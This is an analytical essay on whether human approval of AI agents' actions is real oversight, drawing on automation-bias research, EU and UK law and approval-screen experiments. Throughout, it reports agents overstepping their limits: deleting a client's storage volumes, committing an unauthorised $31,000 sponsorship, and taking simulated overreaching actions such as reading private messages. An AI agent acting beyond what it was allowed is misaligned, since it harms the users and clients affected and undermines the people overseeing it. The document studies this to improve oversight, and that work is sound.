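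However, a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". This interviewee seems to have stopped judging each request separately.

The researchers therefore warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Their warning is also relevant to the argument that a firm that approves fifty-nine similar orders impliedly authorises the sixtieth. The firm could reply that the earlier approvals reflected habit or fatigue. A court might have little sympathy, since it would care more about what the firm allowed than about how tired its employee was.

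The percentages are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom came from the researchers' contacts and online communities for people interested in AI agents. People may also be poor judges of their own attention. Seventy per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the number who reported skimming or approving by default. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knew they had stopped checking, and one called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not even notice when busy.

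That distinction could matter in court. A reviewer who knowingly skips a check on a risky action looks more blameworthy than one whose attention has drifted, although both may have been careless.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer may read every word and still lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring an automated plant may become an inexperienced one. Operators at the time had at least learned to run their plants by hand, but Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have those skills.

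*The oversight paradox* applies this argument to office work, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no new data. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote all their code, but that is one person's impression. Most studies of agents that report catch rates followed people for hours, which is too short to measure a loss of skill over years.

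Because people lose skills they don't use, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in operator training. A firm that buys an agent to save on labour is unlikely to budget for employees to practise doing the agent's job.

### When people add something

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting information because it comes from an automated system. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*. A reviewer with this tendency would block many useful deletions.

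AI advice can also improve human judgment. Hall (2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI tool. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ noticeably, but with the tool they did about 4% better on an overall measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases. They also spent longer looking at the areas that contained lesions, the opposite of what one would expect if they had stopped paying attention.

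The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

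Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, an AI identifying fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

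The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, which is also what a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an action. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

For the storage firm, how much a reviewer adds depends on what they know that the agent does not. An employee who deals with clients might recognise the name on the fourth volume at once and add a great deal. An employee hired only to answer the agent's requests might add very little, or wrongly reject harmless deletions.

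### From advice to agents

Most of this research is about systems that give advice. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. The students in the flight simulator pressed the buttons themselves, and the radiologists gave their own ratings. The evidence on agents that act is newer and comes mainly from the 2026 experiments on catch rates and from users' self-reports.

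Rare errors, repeated requests, competing work and a run of successes should affect a reviewer's attention in much the same way whether the software proposes a diagnosis or a deletion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is much older than modern AI, and the EU thought it established enough to name it in legislation.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, and they could be larger or smaller. A radiologist has to produce a rating, while a reviewer only has to let the agent continue, which makes it easier to approve without forming an opinion. The agent may also have taken dozens of steps that the reviewer never saw. On the other hand, a radiologist and an AI look at the same image, whereas a reviewer may know things about the business that the agent could not have known.

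*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on overseeing AI for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, and says that studies of how people oversee agentic systems in real settings are only beginning. An expert witness could reasonably use the mammography results to explain to a jury why the storage employee accepted a wrong label, but not to show how many careful employees would have opened the link.

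## When does the law treat human review as real?

Human review has legal consequences in European and British law before anyone sues. Some rules require a person to oversee an automated system, and others protect people from decisions in which no person took part. These rules would achieve little if any click counted as review, so courts and regulators have had to work out what separates a real check from a formality.

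### When a decision is "solely" automated

The most developed test comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

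If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Companies therefore have a reason to put someone at the end of an automated process even if that person adds nothing. But regulators do not accept a token review, according to the World Economic Forum's article on deskilling. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

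The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

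The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

An agent's recommendation can therefore count as the decision, even if a person clicks "approve" afterwards. It is less clear which company is responsible for it. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, but an agent's developer often handles personal data only on its customer's instructions, in which case the customer is responsible.

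In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that human involvement in closing drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. Drivers had sued after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud and Uber closed their accounts. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had investigated and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not explained what qualifications the specialists had, and nobody had talked to the drivers first.

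The lower court had found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid, with no human involved. The appeal court also required Ola to explain other automated processes, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

The Uber ruling is bad for a company that plans to rely on its approval log. Uber had to prove that its human review was real, and showing that two people had agreed was not enough.

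The Amsterdam court asked what the reviewers knew and whether they had heard the other side. Those questions were better than asking how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation. Courts applying these tests will want that figure, but it has the same weakness as an approval rate.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new Article 22 that would list the cases in which companies may rely on fully automated decisions. The new article would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes in summer 2026. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

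### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it with new rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's behaviour or characteristics.

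Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British companies may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the outcome. A company that wrongly believes its reviewers are making the decisions can still break the law, because it has probably not set up these safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

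The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that real review requires reviewers to actively check the system's recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO wrote this guidance for the old law and put it under review after Parliament passed the 2025 act. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the details may change.

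### Which agents need an overseer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents, though the European Commission considers its definitions broad enough to cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have both the model and the agent to regulate. In the PocketOS case, those would be Anthropic's Claude and Cursor's coding product. The oversight duties concern the agent, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the act's substantive obligations apply only if the agent is high-risk.

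Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, essential services, policing and critical infrastructure. Screening job applicants is on the list, but writing code, buying mugs or tidying an inbox normally isn't. When the European Commission proposed the act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

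The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that adding human approval does not remove an agent from the high-risk category, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. A developer can claim an exemption for limited work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not just because a person signs off on the result. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an employer could not avoid the high-risk classification by using one agent to rank applicants and another to send the rejections.

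Many more agents could count as high-risk under the draft guidelines' approach to general-purpose products. The European Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if its developer presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act.

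A business can become a "provider", the AI Act's term for a developer, without writing any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that creating an agent to sift CVs can be enough. The business would then need to document and assess the agent as its manufacturer would. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes, by contrast, have no duties as deployers, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

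The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often update agents, so there will be arguments about which updates are significant.

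### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system safely.

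The deployer has to choose those people. Article 26 requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

None of this generally requires an approval step. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a well-placed stop button might sometimes be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can do a great deal of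 harm.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company that makes a person review everything an agent does complies with Article 14 on paper but defeats its purpose. It does defeat the purpose, but Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so giving a person more requests than anyone can read arguably does not comply even on paper. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes the effectiveness requirement more seriously. It argues that oversight that only reacts to an agent has structural limits, so developers may have to design for oversight that begins earlier.

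Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which applies to developers, although deployers control several causes of that bias, including workload and training. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read to give deployers a similar duty. They also expect some developers to do the minimum and add a notice that people tend to over-trust machines. They think such a notice should not be enough, because oversight can't be called effective if nobody has checked whether it works.

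A developer could instead push reviewers toward rejecting recommendations, for example by displaying doubts about every one. That might appear to reduce automation bias, but the deployer would lose the benefit of the good recommendations its staff then rejected.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests they mostly cannot. Green argues that requiring oversight anyway makes things worse, because officials can justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable system by saying that a human will catch its errors. When the system fails, front-line workers take the blame for mistakes they could not realistically have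 caught, while the agency and the vendor avoid scrutiny.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review its reasons. The demand for evidence would be easy to apply to a private company such as a storage firm, but the public review would be hard to apply because companies have no voters to persuade.

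Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that by requiring a task people cannot reliably perform, a regulator in effect requires them to breach their duty. A California bill proposed a rule of this kind, requiring real-time monitoring and human approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure.

The factual part of Green's argument depends on whether better design can reduce reviewers' failures. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that it can, since people caught many more unsafe requests with a better display. A law that requires effective oversight could push companies to adopt such displays, but Green's criticism applies fully to a law that only requires somebody to be present. Article 14 is written to require effective oversight. Whether it achieves this in practice will depend on regulators asking for results.

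The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems would have been rejected without oversight. A company can also cite the failure of human review as a reason to automate more, as Anthropic did when it used its testers' poor results to support making auto mode the default.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Catching errors is only one reason for involving people. Htin borrows a list of human roles from legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Their work also covers roles such as protecting the dignity of the people affected and justifying decisions to them. On this view, a driver about to lose their livelihood should be able to deal with someone who understands what that means, even if the software is more accurate.

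A human reviewer can also listen to the person affected. A driver accused of fraud might explain that they took a strange route to avoid a closed road, which no score would have reflected. The reviewer may also have local knowledge that isn't in the data, as when an employee recognises a client's name. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act could reflect a deliberate choice to accept occasional human error in order to protect human autonomy.

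These arguments all depend on the reviewer paying attention. A reflexive click protects neither a driver's dignity nor the accuracy of the decision. The arguments also fit some agents' work much better than others. A purely technical action, such as deleting a disk, isn't a judgment about a person who should be heard, so the case for reviewing it rests almost entirely on catching errors and on local knowledge.

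### The storage employee under each test

If the storage firm were in the EU, none of these tests would apply, though the employee who approved "Remove unused volumes" would fail most of them. Article 22 protects only people, and the client is a company. Cloud storage may count as critical digital infrastructure under the AI Act, but Annex III covers only safety components of such infrastructure. According to the 2026 amendments, systems intended solely for service efficiency or performance optimisation are not safety components, which seems to exclude an agent that cuts storage costs.

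The firm already has one relevant duty. Like every business that deploys AI, it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though the 2026 amendments softened this requirement.

Suppose instead that the manager had asked the agent to fill a vacancy, and the sixtieth request read "Reject unsuitable applicants" and linked to a list of forty names. The employee again clicked "approve" without looking. Under Article 22, the firm would almost certainly have taken forty solely automated decisions, because the employee relied only on the agent's label. The UK test would give the same result, though a British firm could lawfully have automated the rejections if it had given the applicants the required safeguards.

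Opening the link might not be enough either, because the employee couldn't tell from a list of names whether the applicants could do the job. The firm's position would be much stronger if the link led to the applications themselves, and if the employee knew the job, had time to read them and sometimes disagreed.

From December 2027, the hiring agent would also fall under the AI Act. The approval screen meets Article 14's requirements unevenly.

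| What the overseer must be able to do | What the employee has |
|---|---|
| Understand the agent's limits and notice malfunctions | The label "unsuitable", with no reasons |
| Remain aware of automation bias | No reminder on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | Forty names behind a link |
| Override the output | A reject button |
| Stop the agent safely | No stop button on the screen |

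The reject button is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell whether to press it, even though it is the easiest of these to build and probably the first a developer will mention. The firm would have a separate problem under Article 26, because it gave the job to an employee who had other work to finish and no evident training in recruitment.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular rejection would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows bias and expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps. Time stamps showing sixty approvals a second apart would be fairly persuasive evidence of bias.

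Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer was. In one example, ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's 80% fairness threshold. But with so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who approves the list may have deferred to the system, or may have judged the process fair despite the missed threshold.

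### What a breach is worth to the victim

Breaching Article 14 or 26 of the EU AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. For Article 22 of the GDPR, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The injured party receives none of this money. Fines imposed by the EU's AI Office, for instance, go into the EU's general budget.

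The GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation if a breach of its rules caused them damage. A rejected applicant could use it, but would have to prove loss or distress, and a careful human might well have rejected them too. The AI Act contains no comparable right, so people harmed by a breach of it must sue under other laws, such as national negligence rules or the Product Liability Directive.

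A breach can still help claimants prove carelessness. In many American states, violating a safety statute can establish negligence by itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. German law has a similar rule for breaches of "protective" laws, and the rule can also cover purely financial loss. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties count as protective laws. Even if they do, the storage client would struggle, because Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which don't include a company's lost files.

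A court can also use the oversight rules as a guide to what a careful firm would do, even where they do not formally apply. Htin connects oversight to the Learned Hand formula, which some American judges use to decide whether a precaution was required. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If opening the link takes 20 seconds and the employee's time is worth $60 an hour, looking costs about 33 cents. That is worthwhile against a $100,000 loss if the chance of preventing the loss is greater than about one in 300,000.

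The formula's answer is less obvious when checking would not help. Htin gives the example of a doctor asked to verify a tumour that only the AI can detect. The burden of checking is then practically infinite, so a court might find that nobody was negligent. But checking is only one precaution. A firm whose reviewer cannot judge an agent's deletions can still keep backups or delay the deletions by 48 hours, and a client could argue that the firm was careless to rely on the reviewer instead.

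## What makes an approval step work better?

The firm could change what the storage employee has to decide, how often, and what happens after a wrong click. Researchers have tried several of these changes on people who supervise agents, but for others the only evidence comes from medicine, aviation or browser warnings. Telling the employee to concentrate would probably achieve little, because the errors are rare, the requests are repetitive and the screen is vague.

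### Rules written in advance

Someone who answers the same kind of approval request fifty times a day might prefer to answer it once. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven of these served the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

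Thirty-four participants approved or rejected every action. Another 44 saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Overreach approved when the software asked | Average time spent |
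|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 60% | 18 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 54% | 10 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 67% | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences among the actions, Yan found that people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points and less certain. Rules reduced the number of requests, but they did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

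The rules did so badly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 more went ahead under "allow" rules, so participants had individually approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

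The "never" rules still stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, whether or not anybody was paying attention. But they also stopped 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and no useful ones, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known in advance how it would turn out. A narrower rule, such as one limited to a particular recipient or amount, might be easier to commit to, but Yan did not test any.

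The 67% approval rate also needs careful interpretation, because participants who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the people still answering were probably more permissive. This difference in who answered can't explain the lower share of overreach blocked, since that figure includes the automatic blocks. It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions. Some also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to a similar example later set the rule to "ask", and in 24 of those cases they approved the action when it came up.

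The storage firm already had the equivalent of an "ask" rule for deletions. A rule never to delete a disk containing a client's files would have blocked the sixtieth request without involving the employee, provided the software could identify those disks.

### Automated review

The AI model in Yan's experiment picked out all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved nearly half of them, so selecting requests better did not improve their answers. In Anthropic's comparison, the automated check could block commands by itself, and it stopped far more of the dangerous ones than the testers did.

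Automated review can relieve people of routine requests, but it sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. It also changes who made the decision, since no human reviewer approved the actions that the program let through.

### Fewer requests, for the actions that matter

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and five are harmful. An employee who has to approve all 500 might catch one in ten of the harmful ones, so on most days at least four get through. If a filter instead picks out 25 actions, including four of the harmful ones, and the employee catches two of those four, three get through, including the one the filter missed. These numbers are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and also finds that it is safest to request approval for only some actions. It did not test the model on human reviewers.

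Yan's results don't support the idea that showing people fewer requests helps them block overreach. People who saw ten requests blocked no more of it than people who saw eighteen. But eighteen requests in one short session may be too few to tire anyone.

The best evidence for concentrating human review on selected cases comes from breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, one group had the usual reading by two radiologists. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the highest-risk ones were read by two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group required 44% fewer readings and had more cancers detected, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement in detection came from redirecting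 their attention.

An agent's actions need a different sorting rule, and an obvious candidate is whether someone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?*, ranging from actions that change nothing to actions nobody can reverse. They replayed recorded agent runs to see how often software using these classes would have asked for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a crude rule that separates reading from writing.

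In runs where someone had attacked the agent, it did flag all 29 harmful actions instead of 18, but it caught the extra 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as possible leaks. Sorting actions by reversibility is also hard. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft list.

No trial appears to have compared reviewers who see every request with reviewers who see only the irreversible or costly ones. The closest is the web-agent experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which participants nearly always checked when the agent asked them at an important moment. The experiment had no comparison group that received many trivial requests.

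### Reviewing the plan before the work

A plan shows what its steps are meant to achieve together, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing a plan improves the result. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card and planning a trip. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, and others had to accept it.

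Editing helped in the task with the worst plan, which had combined two actions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. None of the participants who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. In the three tasks where the plan was already good, editing made it worse on average. In one of them, success fell from around 90% to around 80%. Participants also found the planning work more demanding and frustrating.

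Plan review did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent, either. Many people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. In the trip-planning task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. The success rate was 6% or lower when the agent worked alone and about 22% when people could step in during the work.

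An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. A person who checks only at the end then has to find where it went wrong, which is an argument for checking along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a method for choosing checkpoints based on the agent's error rate and the time each check takes. In a simulation with 48 people, checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single final check, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. When the error came late, checkpoints made the task take slightly longer.

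The experiment measured time and did not test whether the checkpoints prevented harm, although 83% of participants believed they helped prevent harmful errors. The case for checking early is simpler for actions with lasting effects, such as sending an email, because a check at the end comes after the agent has acted.

### Saying what the action will do

Hossain and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for any change to the approval screen itself. Twenty people used each of their four displays, so we can see roughly where the best display's advantage came from.

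| What the request displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 33 seconds |

Most of the gain came from showing people the facts. Stating the effect in one place seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The single statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller displays.

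The better display also takes twice as long as a short description. At 33 seconds each, the storage employee's sixty requests would take 33 minutes instead of 16. The extra time seems reasonable for deletions, but if a firm used the better display for every trivial request, its employees would soon stop reading.

A clear statement can also be wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their software missed 11% of violations. They have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice a mistaken summary. That is a concern because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned display left people more confident in the errors they missed.

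*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests also make clear whether the user can reverse an action. This is sensible and takes little effort, but no trial seems to have tested whether it changes what people approve. A false assurance that an action can be undone could even make them less careful.

Research on browser warnings suggests that the layout of the buttons matters as well as the words. In 2015, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. Users didn't understand the danger much better, but many more turned back when the design made the safe choice prominent. An agent's approval screen can't simply copy this design, because turning back from an insecure website is nearly always safe, while rejecting most of an agent's requests would stop useful work. A prominent "reject" button makes more sense for the few requests that would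 destroy something.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

The words "Remove unused volumes" gave the employee the agent's conclusion before any evidence. The software could instead list the four volumes with their owners and have the employee select those that are safe to delete. Designers call this kind of interruption a *cognitive forcing function*, because it makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from safety checks in medicine and aviation, such as requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

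*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two review exercises with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined the assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but they did not do reliably better than the control group. In a statistical model that accounted for differences among participants and tasks, their feedback was less accurate than the control group's. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

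Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's work before giving a first rating, so it didn't test whether it helps to make your own judgment first. The best test of that is a 2022 study in which Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first seems to make people more independent, which helps only if their own judgment is good.

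It also means doing part of the agent's job, so it is practical only for rare and serious requests. It may still help the approver legally, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who looked at the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than towards one who looked only afterwards.

### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 45% of unsafe requests and a second reviewer independently catches 45% of the rest, together they catch about 70%. The second reviewer adds less if the two reviews are not independent. Two employees who read the same three-word request and see the same label, "unused", will tend to make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has opened the link.

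No experiment appears to have tested pairs of people approving an agent's actions. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a flight simulation. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the computer aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Two readers are standard in breast screening in much of Europe, but each radiologist examines the image itself rather than countersigning a request. A second reviewer is therefore most likely to help if they start from different information. For the storage firm, the second reviewer might be the person who manages the client's account.

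### Planted errors

An employer can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request they should reject. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes this for banks and similar firms. The software would show the reviewer a proposal with a material error and block it from taking effect, even if the reviewer approved it. Anthropic's experiment on its testers worked in much the same way, so the method can measure how often reviewers catch bad requests.

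Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, but nobody seems to have tested this with agents. Evidence from visual search is somewhat encouraging. Airport scanners already insert pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and the volunteers learned what they had missed. They continued to perform better when targets became rare again. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers also improved after seeing their results, though practice may explain part of that.

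A firm learns little about an individual reviewer from a few planted errors. If an employee catches five out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The firm must either run many more tests or judge its reviewers as a group. It also has to act on what it learns, because a record of failed tests would be very useful to an injured client's lawyer.

AI companies have published little of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors do most of the checking on agents that carry out AI research, and that they pass possible problems to human staff. Nobody has run or published a comparable test of how well those staff perform.

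### Making a wrong approval less costly

All these measures are meant to improve the reviewer's decision. Backups, delays and spending caps limit the damage when that decision is wrong. They are needed because users cannot always undo the damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the reports of damaged files with a known outcome involved data that the user could not fully recover.

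The paper that collected those reports also introduces a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, the original files were still intact, but a user would have had to spot the problem in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without the system, and interrupted the user less often.

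Protection like this can add little running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the agent's working environment after every step. This added 1% to the running time in one set of tests and less than 3% in another, while saving full copies by a more conventional method added 20% and 59%. A firm may find it hard to prove that keeping earlier versions would have been too burdensome.

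In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file erased the work that someone else had done on it since. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. A backup can't undo a disclosure, because people who read a leaked document still know what it said. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the ability to undo actions is rare, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments.

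A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers were at the rental counters the next day. It probably would not have saved the storage client's archive, which nobody had opened for months, but a backup kept for a year might have. Yan suggests, but has not tested, a much shorter countdown during which the user could cancel a reversible action.

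No trial has tested spending caps, but their main benefit follows from arithmetic. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent had been unable to commit more than $500 in total, it could not have agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship, even if he had carelessly approved it. The cap has to apply to the total, since an agent limited to $500 per purchase could still spend $31,000 over sixty-two purchases. It has to cover promises as well as payments, because Heyneman's agent caused the trouble without paying anyone.

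## Who should bear the loss when approval fails?

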